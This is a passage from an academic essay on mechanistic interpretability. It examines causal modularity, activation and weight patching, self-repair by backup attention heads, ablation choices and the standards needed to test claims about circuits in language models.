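A modeller can avoid this by treating w as a variable with arrows to h₁ and h₂, as LeRoy would recommend. The equations then stay the same when w changes, and the edit counts as an intervention on w. But it is still a poor test of what h₁ does. It breaks Woodward's condition M2 because it affects y by a route that bypasses h₁. Of the increase of 4 in y, 3 came through h₂.

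A programmer could also give h₁ its own copy of the weight and change only the copy, which would alter the equation for h₁ but not the one for h₂. So the two equations can change separately, though not by an edit to the weight they share. Whether a network is modular at the level of equations depends on which changes we consider, as it did for Haavelmo.

The transformer, the usual design for language models, relies heavily on shared weights. It divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. In McGrath and colleagues' notation, the output of the feedforward network at layer l and position t is

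m = MLP(z),

where z is the list of activations at position t that the feedforward network receives. The values of m and z differ between positions, but a layer uses the same function, with the same weights, at all of them. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore gives each layer 1,000 equations for m, all with the same weights.

If a researcher overwrites the feedforward output at the third position of the fifth layer, the feedforward outputs at the other 999 positions in that layer stay the same. Activations at later positions may change in later layers, because attention carries information forward, but no other equation changes. If the researcher instead edits the fifth layer's feedforward weights, all 1,000 of that layer's feedforward equations change, and they stay changed for every text the model reads afterwards.

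Weights can also be shared between components at the same position. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and in some models groups of heads share the weights that compute their keys and values. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to change one head at a time, so they replaced only the weights for its queries and output, which no other head uses.

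### Changing weights and changing activations

Sun and colleagues start with two models of the same design, one ordinary and one further trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of a single component from the second model into the first and measure how much of the second model's internal response to an instruction this restores. They also copy the component's activation instead of its weights and compare the results.

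A made-up chain of two units shows why these can differ. Let h = w × x, g = v × h and y = g, where x is the input and y is the output. In the ordinary model, w and v are both 1. Further training raises w to 3 and leaves v at 1. For an input of 2, the ordinary model outputs 2 and the further-trained model outputs 6.

| What the researcher copies into the ordinary model | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
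| The activation h | 6 |
| The activation g | 6 |
| The weight w | 6 |
| The weight v | 2 |

Copying the activation g fully restores the trained model's output, even though training did not change the weight that computes g from h. This works because g carries the effect of a change made earlier in the network. Sun and colleagues report a similar division in real models, where the ability to follow instructions comes from changed weights in early components, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the resulting signal, and later components turn it into text.

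So an experiment on activations may be a poor guide to which weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests this on facts stored in language models. For each fact, it compares how strongly each layer's activations helped to restore the correct answer with whether editing that layer's weights changed the fact. Its subtitle reports "surprising differences" between the two.

The answer also depends on the method used to edit the weights. In *Behemoth* (2026), a study of models trained on artificial facts, activation patching identified the first feedforward block at the token that names a fact's subject. ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer, also worked best in that block. But changing the facts by further training left the model most accurate when the training altered the last blocks, which the patching results gave little reason to expect.

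This is consistent with the modularity of activation changes. A patching experiment correctly predicts the effect of overwriting an activation in one run. An edit to the weights changes how activations depend on their causes, at every position and for every input, so researchers have to test its side effects separately. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes one such test. The researchers edit some weights to change a chosen set of features, which are patterns of activation that may have a recognisable meaning. They then run the model on a million tokens and record which other features changed. A score of 1 means that only the chosen features changed, and a score near 0 means that the edit disturbed many others. Because the scores of stronger and weaker edits are not directly comparable, they also compare the score with that of random edits.

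### The Markov condition without noise

The causal Markov condition constrains a network of this kind very little. Asiaee notes that nothing inside the network is random once the input is given. An activation's parents therefore fully determine its value, so every hidden activation and output satisfies the condition automatically.

If each word is a separate variable, the condition fails for the inputs, because neighbouring words in a sentence are correlated and the computation graph has no arrows between them. It still holds for everything computed from the inputs. Treating the whole input as one variable removes the problem.

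A proposed circuit therefore gains no support from satisfying the condition if its equations fit the data exactly. The faulty summary y = 2h₁ satisfies it when x₂ is always 0, because x₁ determines h₁ and h₁ determines y. The reversed graph, y → h₂ → h₁ → x₁, also satisfies it on these data, like the graph in which Cheryl's migraines caused her potassium deficiency.

Failing the condition can reveal that a model has left out a variable, as Cheryl's model left out potassium. Suppose x₂ varies, but a researcher leaves it out and draws arrows only from x₁ to h₁ and h₂. With x₁ fixed at 2, h₁ and h₂ are both 2 when x₂ is 0, while h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1 when x₂ is 1, so the researcher can still work out h₂ from h₁.

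Some networks use random numbers internally, including diffusion models that generate images. McGrath and colleagues represent each source of randomness as an additional exogenous variable. If the modeller leaves these variables out, they become error terms, and the condition regains some force. Suppose the small network added independent noise to h₁ and h₂, with x₂ still at 0. Then x₁ would still help to predict y after h₁ was known, so the summary that runs from x₁ to h₁ to y would fail, and we could detect the missing arrow from observational data alone.

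## Do circuit components keep their roles when others are changed?

Researchers usually describe a circuit component by its role, such as copying a name or detecting a repeated word. They often identify these roles by ablating components one at a time, which works best if the other components behave as before. The first detailed circuit for a language model task gave reason to doubt that they do.

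### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the indirect object. The circuit they identified contains 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

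Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for Mary minus its score for John, which averaged 3.56. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying the name. They picked out the eight of these heads with the most direct influence on the output and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured John.

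They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains the network to work without them.

They also tested the whole circuit by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then comparing the logit differences. The two stayed close when the ablated heads were random sets or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for sets that maximized the gap, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore badly mispredicts the effects of some combinations of ablations.

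### Self-repair in other models

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every layer contributed directly to the model's top answer. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the first response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

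Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token and nothing else responds, replacing its output should lower that score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair.

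They found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. Those layers could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on the next, and sometimes the correct token's score rose. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain this.

Rushing and Nanda found that erasure is one mechanism of repair. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They found that a few of these neurons often accounted for much of the repair, though which neurons did so varied by prompt.

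Something similar happens in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit when the name movers are ablated. Two other heads normally lower the score of a name that the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the circuit's self-repair to them and finds that the other backup heads work differently.

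### The same equation with a different input

In all these experiments, researchers overwrote activations and left the weights alone. The ablation therefore changed the backup heads' inputs but not their equations, although terms like "self-repair" and "backup" suggest that the heads themselves changed. Each layer of a transformer takes as input a running total of the earlier layers' outputs, so the name movers' output is part of the input to every layer after them. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so only heads in later layers can respond to an ablation.

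A made-up example shows how this works. Let s be the strength of the evidence for Mary, N the output of a name mover, B the output of a backup in a later layer, and y the model's score for Mary:

- N = s
- B = 0.9 × ReLU(s − N)
- y = N + B

Normally N equals s, so the backup contributes nothing. A researcher who studied only the undisturbed model might draw the circuit as s → N → y, with the equation y = N. With s at 2, the results are as follows:

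| Change | N | B | y in the network | y according to the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N set to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| N set to 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| N set to 0 and B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation for B holds in each of the first three rows, and the equation for y holds in all four, so the network is modular at the level of equations. The circuit is not modular, because y = N stops holding whenever someone sets N below s. Like the summary of the two-unit network, the circuit omits a route to the output. Adding a box for B labeled "inactive" would not fix this, because the circuit also needs arrows from s and N to B.

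McGrath and colleagues describe the Hydra effect with a similar toy model. Their backup is a function of the input and the main component, and this function stays the same whether or not anyone intervenes. It gives 0 when the main component has its normal value and supplies the missing amount otherwise.

Rushing and Nanda provide evidence that real backup heads also work like this. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names in the indirect-object task if a researcher gives them the input that the name movers normally read. This change is drastic, since it amounts to deleting everything between the two layers, but it shows that the backups can copy names without any change to their weights.

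So when researchers alter only activations or prompts, we already know that no component's equation has changed, but they can discover which dependence the circuit left out. Circuit diagrams commonly omit the dependences created by softmax, which makes a head's attention to different positions add up to 1, and by normalization, which may account for about 30% of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

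### Finding the missing arrows

A backup that is inactive in the normal model is hard to find. In the example above, B is 0 until someone lowers N, so ablating B alone has no effect, and neither does ablating a component unrelated to the task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring one component at a time in the undisturbed model can fail to distinguish a backup from an unrelated component. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers working and once after ablating them, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time.

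They tested this on GPT-2 small, using the eight known backup heads. Given one of these backups and one other head, both picked at random, their method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undisturbed model.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups cause the repair. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they instead held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is the experiment in the last row of the table, where blocking the omitted route brings the network closer to the circuit.

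Adding heads to a circuit can also make it respond more like the full model. The circuit's response to losing the name movers initially differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that the method ranked highest reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50. The method did less well in 12 further tests on several mechanisms. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair more often than not in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

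### A switch or a slope

The known backups contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so they were not completely inactive. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is an influence that was already present. An ordinary ablation gives only two measurements, one before and one after. These cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's output.

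To tell them apart, the researchers asked four models, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the model's answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values for the partner statement, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

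The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed roughly linearly with the core signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. One neuron in Gemma normally lowered the score for the correct verdict. It lowered the score less as the core signal weakened, and raised the score once the signal had reversed far enough. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted two intermediate steps fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern.

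This is good evidence against a switch for these components, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. The evidence comes from two tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity.

Whether a component responds steadily to changes in another or switches on only when the other fails makes no difference to modularity, since a fixed equation can describe either response. It does affect which components belong in the circuit. A component that responds steadily already affects the undisturbed model, so a circuit that omits it is incomplete even as an account of normal operation. If a backup stays at 0 until something fails, omitting it makes the circuit incomplete only as an account of what happens under ablation.

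Some components also counteract others in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of the seven model families tested, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). When the researchers intervened on one layer, the next layer's correction varied with how strongly the first had written.

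Anyone who infers a layer's role from its output alone may therefore credit that layer with something the next layer removes. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it does not explain the original backup heads.

### Changing the prompt

A circuit can also fail when only the prompt changes. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts in which both names appear more than once. In one, a remark that Mary was happy comes just before "John gave a drink to". The algorithm proposed by Wang and colleagues, which drops the repeated name and outputs the other, should not work here, yet the model still ranks Mary above John about 89% of the time.

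The circuit does better than the model. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind, and its last column covers a version of the circuit with extra arrows.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with extra arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | No arrows added |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

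A circuit that outperforms the network is not an accurate description of it. Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to how researchers test circuits, which is by ablating every path outside the circuit. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John". The test removes all information about the second "Mary", so the circuit always suppresses John and gets the right answer. In the full model, these heads receive information about both repetitions, and one of the heads that direct attention away from a name attends to both about equally.

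The researchers then searched for new circuits for the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all the original arrows, plus ten arrows for each extra "Mary". So the heads still detect repetition and suppress repeated names, but now two names are repeated. The original circuit omitted the extra arrows because they made little difference on prompts where Mary appeared only once. Adding them corrects most of the error, although the new circuits produce only about four-fifths of the model's logit difference.

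### Changing the weights

Editing weights can change a component's own equation. If researchers set a head's output weights to zero, the head's equation changes, but any component that does not share those weights keeps its own. The later layers receive the same input as if the researchers had replaced the head's output with zero at every position, so the backups will respond as they would to that ablation. A researcher who deletes one head to remove a behaviour may therefore find that the behaviour survives.

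Further training is harder to analyse because it can change the equations of the main components and their backups together. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of their four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and found the same kind of response. The pattern of components that counteract the core therefore predates that training. This result does not show that any particular component kept the same slope, which would require comparing the two versions component by component.

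They also disturbed the models by learning small changes to singular values, which determine how strongly a weight matrix acts in different directions. The components that had responded to changes in the core activation responded to this disturbance too. This result suggests that the response does not depend on one method of intervening, but it is less direct evidence than editing a single component and checking all the others would provide.

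### What to put in place of an activation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with another value, commonly zero, its average over many inputs, or its activation on another input. The full network's equations hold for any of these values. A circuit may hold only within some range of values, which Hausman and Woodward's requirement allows, so the choice of replacement can affect whether the circuit appears correct.

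Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average rather than zero, because later components may depend on the head's average output and because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. In all their original sentences one name appears twice, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over similar sentences with three different names, which removed that information but kept the grammar.

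Rushing and Nanda found that the replacement can even change the direction of the result. When they replaced a helpful output of one head in the small model Pythia-160M with zero, the score of the correct token sometimes rose. This replacement had reduced the overall size of the activations, so the model's later rescaling amplified everything else.

Ahmad and colleagues put all replacements on one scale, which they call the dose. If a is a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement, replacing it with v gives a dose of

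λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 reverses it. Take two made-up pairs of statements with the same midpoint, 5, and suppose that the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 6:

| Replacement value | Dose when the activations are 8 and 2 | Dose when the activations are 5.5 and 4.5 |
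|---|---|---|
| The midpoint, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The average, 6 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Zero | −1.67 | −10 |

Only the midpoint removes the signal in both pairs. The average weakens it in the first pair but doubles it in the second, and setting the activation to zero reverses and amplifies it in both. Replacing the original activation with the one from the partner statement gives a dose of exactly −1, but an activation from an unrelated input could give almost any dose.

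These differences affect how much self-repair a study reports. If a later component responds linearly to the dose, moving the dose from 1 to −1.67 changes its contribution 2.67 times as much as moving it from 1 to 0. But Ahmad and colleagues confirmed a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1, and below −1 the response levels off. They also note that Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions between components in GPT-2 small grow in proportion to how far a patch moves an activation. Two studies of the same head can therefore disagree about its backups only because they used different replacements.

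### Measuring agreement under intervention

The simplest score for a circuit divides its performance by the network's. A ratio near 1 is supposed to show that the circuit is faithful, but it is little evidence about the effects of interventions, and a high ratio can be a bad sign. The original indirect-object circuit scores 2.6 on the prompts that mention Mary three times.

Asiaee defines interventional fidelity as the average agreement between a network and a simpler model of it, over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions. In each trial, the researcher draws two inputs at random, swaps some internal values between them in both models, and compares the outputs. If the models disagree in 5% of trials, the fidelity is 95%.

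He tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each simpler version kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The best agreement with the network was 99% when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The "certified" part of Asiaee's method uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. At the 10% setting, 64 trials were enough to establish that the best version had a fidelity of at least 90%.

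He also applied these intervals to a different score, for circuits of 3 to 13 heads in the indirect-object task. To compute it, the researcher corrupts the prompt, restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. All the circuits recovered 96% or 97% of it. Even the three name movers alone recovered 96%, though Wang and colleagues had found that ablating them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Both results can hold because either the name movers or their backups can carry the answer. A circuit can therefore have an almost perfect recovery score and still omit the heads that take over when it fails. The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it would not reveal a circuit that outperforms the network.

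An average can hide rare failures too. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they chose sets of heads at random, but very large ones when they searched for sets that produced them. Asiaee's method lets a researcher test suspected failures more often and then reweight the results, so that the average still describes the original choice of interventions. In his experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for certifying good scores. He says that certification makes the estimate of a chosen score reliable but cannot show that the score measures the right thing.

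Researchers have not yet agreed on what standards a circuit must meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes standards in the field as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluating the field's claims. A test of a claim about what happens when a component fails has to include ablating that component and letting the rest of the network respond.

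## Which version each kind of circuit claim needs

Whether a failed prediction refutes a circuit depends on what the researchers claimed for it. They may be making any of four claims:

1. This component affects the behaviour.
2. These components carry out these steps.
3. This circuit alone produces the behaviour.
4. Editing this mechanism will change only this behaviour.

The claims need different amounts of modularity. How much each one needs follows from Woodward's conditions on interventions and the definitions of modularity.

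### A component that makes a difference

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical patching experiment. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The model also completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researcher then reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component affects the answer.

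One such result is enough, because the claim is only that some intervention on the component changes the output. The intervention must be a proper one and, in particular, must not affect the output by a route that bypasses the component (Woodward's condition M2). Overwriting a single activation in a running program meets this condition. The rest of the network need not be modular under other interventions. If a bug made some distant component fail whenever someone overwrote a different one, the result about France would still stand.

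Lange and Kording point out that the do-calculus depends on modularity. That matters to someone who has to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data, as with the job-training programme. A researcher who can carry out the intervention and read the output doesn't have to calculate the effect.

The first claim is weak because it implies neither that the component is necessary nor that it is sufficient. Because of self-repair, an ablation with no effect does not refute the claim. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and they propose patching as the test. But in the German run, the rest of the network is still processing a question about a capital. Patching a component that carried only the country's name would change "Berlin" to "Paris" here, and "German" to "French" on a question about languages. Patching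 therefore shows only that a component is sufficient given what the rest of the network supplies.

### A sequence of steps

To say that a component carries out a step is to say what it would do with inputs that it may never receive in that combination. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on a task that psychologists have set to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of items, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". Let the items A₁ to A₄ each be 0 or 1, and let match(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they are not. Two methods always give the same answer, C:

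- **Method one:** B₁ = match(A₁, A₂), B₂ = match(A₃, A₄), C = match(B₁, B₂)
- **Method two:** D₁ = match(A₁, A₂), D₂ = match(match(A₁, A₂), match(A₃, A₄)), C = D₂

In method two, D₁ has no effect on the answer. Suppose a network uses method two, and a researcher finds D₁ and concludes that the network uses method one. D₁ always has the value that B₁ should have, and the answers are always right. An intervention reveals the mistake:

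| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | Answer by either method | Method one with B₁ set to 0 | Method two with D₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researcher is right only if C = match(B₁, B₂) and the equation for B₂ both keep holding when someone overwrites B₁. In general, every equation in the circuit has to hold under interventions on the circuit's other components, individually and in combination. This is equation-level modularity restricted to the circuit. Level invariance would be too weak, since the faulty equation Z = 7X + W satisfies it.

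The requirement applies only over the range the researcher claims, here the values 0 and 1. It also doesn't cover components outside the circuit, as long as they are left to run normally.

### Nothing else needed

The third claim does cover the components outside the circuit. Suppose a network decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. Two units, h₁ and h₂, each compute the answer separately, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who sets h₂ to 0 finds that the output is still right for all four input pairs, and might conclude that h₁ alone produces the behaviour.

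Now suppose the researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but sets h₂ to the value it takes on (0, 1). The output becomes 1, which is wrong. So h₁ gives the right output only when h₂ is 0 or agrees with h₁. If "alone" means that nothing else matters, the circuit's equations must hold under any change outside the circuit within the stated range.

Changing the outside components one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together, just as measuring heads one at a time can miss a backup. Suppose the output is c + u × v, where c comes from the circuit and u and v are outside components that are normally 0. Setting only one of them to 1 has no effect, but setting both to 1 adds 1 to the output.

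GPT-2 small has 118 attention heads outside the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be more than 10³⁵ combinations, which is too many to test. In practice, researchers can only sample from a stated set of joint changes or prove something from the weights.

### An edit without side effects

Suppose that a component h responds to mentions of France, and that two later components use it to score facts about the capital and the language:

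- h = w × F, where F is 1 if the prompt mentions France and 0 otherwise
- Capital = a × h
- Language = b × h

Let the weights w, a and b be 1, 4 and 3. An engineer wants to remove only the fact about the capital.

| Edit | Score for the capital | Score for the language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| a set to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| w set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting a to 0 works because it replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. It would fail if a and b were a single shared weight, since the edit would change two equations. So the fourth claim needs equation-level modularity under changes to the weights.

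An edit is free of side effects only if it also meets a further condition, that no other behaviour depends on the component whose equation it changes. Setting w to 0 also changes only the equation for h, yet it removes both facts.

As with facts stored in language models, tests that only overwrite activations may be a poor guide to such an edit. Millière and Buckner expect a validated circuit to give significant control over behaviour, including "targeted editing of model computations", but that expectation goes beyond the evidence if the circuit was validated only by patching.

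| Claim | What has to hold | What a test has to change |
|---|---|---|
| This component affects the behaviour | One intervention changes the output only by way of the component | That component, once |
| These components carry out these steps | Each equation in the circuit survives interventions on the circuit's other components, over the range claimed | The circuit's components, alone and together |
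| This circuit alone produces the behaviour | The same equations also survive joint changes to everything outside the circuit | The outside components, in combination |
| Editing this mechanism will change only this behaviour | Changing its weights leaves every other equation intact, and no other behaviour depends on it | The weights, while measuring many other behaviours |

### Choosing the variables to fit

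These requirements take the components as given, but a researcher who wants to find method one in a network that uses method two can redefine the variables. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be match(D₁, D₂). In the undisturbed network, B₂ then equals match(A₃, A₄), as it should. To "set B₁ to 0", the researcher sets D₁ to 0 and also rewrites the equation for D₂, so that D₂ is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. The answers in the two rows of the earlier table then become 0 and 1, as they would under method one. The network passes the test for the second claim, but only because the researcher has counted two replacements as one intervention.

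Sutter and colleagues take this furthest with their theorem that researchers can match any network to any algorithm. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
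- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A translation can therefore compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have and assign it its own coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. When someone swaps a variable's value, the translation maps the new combination of coordinates to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

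Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations and measured how often the network and the algorithm gave the same output after a swap. On a version of the two-pair task, flexible translations matched a small trained network almost perfectly at every layer, and reached over 80% agreement on a network with random weights. The untrained language models that passed every test were Pythia models, tested on the indirect-object task. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem because an untrained network does not solve the task.

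In the two-pair task, agreement stayed at only about 50% for an algorithm that merely copies the first item and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was not powerful enough. Agreement was also low when they tested a translation for the indirect-object task on names it had not been trained on.

Geiger and colleagues accept that if variables can be chosen this freely, modularity adds nothing on its own. The interventions defined by a translation are always "suitably modular", so on a minimal interventionist view the network implements the algorithm. They argue that a good explanation must do more, such as predict how the network will handle new inputs and respond to further training. A translation that fails on new names does badly by that standard.

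Another possible answer, which Geiger and colleagues do not give, is that modularity rules something out if researchers have to decide before the test which operations count as setting one variable. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show how a change of variables can break this rule. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 1. Define Y₁ as 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂ as X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 then makes Y₁ equal to Y₂. This is a hard intervention on X₁ but not on Y₁, because it does not fix Y₁ at one value.

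Zaghw and colleagues prove which changes of variables are always safe. If each concept corresponds to a block of coordinates, researchers may recode the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, and may rearrange coordinates if they track which block each belongs to. Any other reversible change breaks at least one high-level description built on those blocks, though it may preserve others. The rewritten version of method two mixes D₁ with D₂, so it is not always safe if those are separate blocks. Researchers still have to choose the blocks themselves, because the theorem gives no method for choosing them.

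### Control without use

Many researchers allow only linear translations, partly to avoid this problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear translations can mislead too. It describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model uses this neuron, but a linear translation can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

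Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let g be the idle neuron's activation, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let s be the activation along a direction that the model does use, and suppose the model predicts a plural verb when s is above 0. Every subject in the data is singular, with s at −1. A researcher describes these activations by g and r, where r = s − 2g. For a sentence about a man, r = −1 − 2(−1) = 1. The researcher then copies g from a sentence about a woman and leaves r at 1. Since s = r + 2g, s rises from −1 to 3, and the model predicts a plural verb.

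To change the gender g while holding r fixed, the researcher also had to change s, which affects the verb directly. So although the intervention seems to change only the gender, it breaks condition M2 when the variables are g and s, and it does not even establish that g affects the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear translation of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They found one for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B. In Llama-3.1-8B, they also examined a more plausible variable, which would record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Copying its value from "18 and 11", where there is nothing to carry, into "27 and 64" changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the textbook method predicts. But removing the two dimensions containing this variable reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.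 Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

This is good evidence that the model does not normally rely on those dimensions to carry, though the researchers note that self-repair might hide some of the loss. Overwriting the dimensions still changes the sum. The experiment therefore supports the first claim about the dimensions as a group, but not the second, that the model carries a one by this step.

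### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Even with fixed components, more than one circuit can pass. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network that computes whether two inputs differ, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Starting from candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network. These numbers grew with network size.

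Some of these rival explanations are compatible. In the network with h₁ and h₂, each unit gives the right output when the other is set to 0. But the third claim, that a unit alone produces the behaviour even if the other takes its value from a different input, can be true of at most one of the two units. Suppose h₁ takes its value from (0, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1). If h₁ alone produces the behaviour, the output should be 0, the correct output for (0, 0). If h₂ alone produces it, the output should be 1, the correct output for (0, 1).

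The same argument rules out any two circuits that share no components, provided that neither feeds the other and the input reaches the output only through them. So requiring circuits to survive joint changes outside them reduces the number of candidates, and can remove all the small ones. Here neither unit alone meets the requirement, and the only circuit that does contains both.

Modularity does not single out one description of a circuit. If a researcher swaps the labels 0 and 1 throughout, an AND gate becomes an OR gate, and both descriptions make the same predictions about every intervention. This kind of ambiguity seems harmless, because it only renames values within a component.

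Méloux and colleagues leave open how much uniqueness matters. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, or state their practical goals and accept any explanation that meets them. For someone who wants to predict and control a network, two circuits that yield the same predictions for all the relevant interventions are equally good.

Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an interpretation without choosing one. They rely on the principle that altering components outside a circuit should not change the algorithm the circuit carries out. For the indirect-object task, they made ten such altered versions of each model and compared the models' internal activations. A score near 1 means that the versions of one model are hard to tell from those of another. The scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that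 the two families use different circuits. The method assumes that the altered components play no part in the behaviour, which is close to the third claim, so it cannot be used to test that claim.

### Explanations without separable parts

Philosophers who write about interpretability disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should stop assuming that it does. In biology, a neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and the product of another involving ion channels, and neither level is more real. They think that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best one may depend on whether the goal is to control outputs or to detect deception. When a method splits one feature into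 several finer ones, they see no need to ask which version is true.

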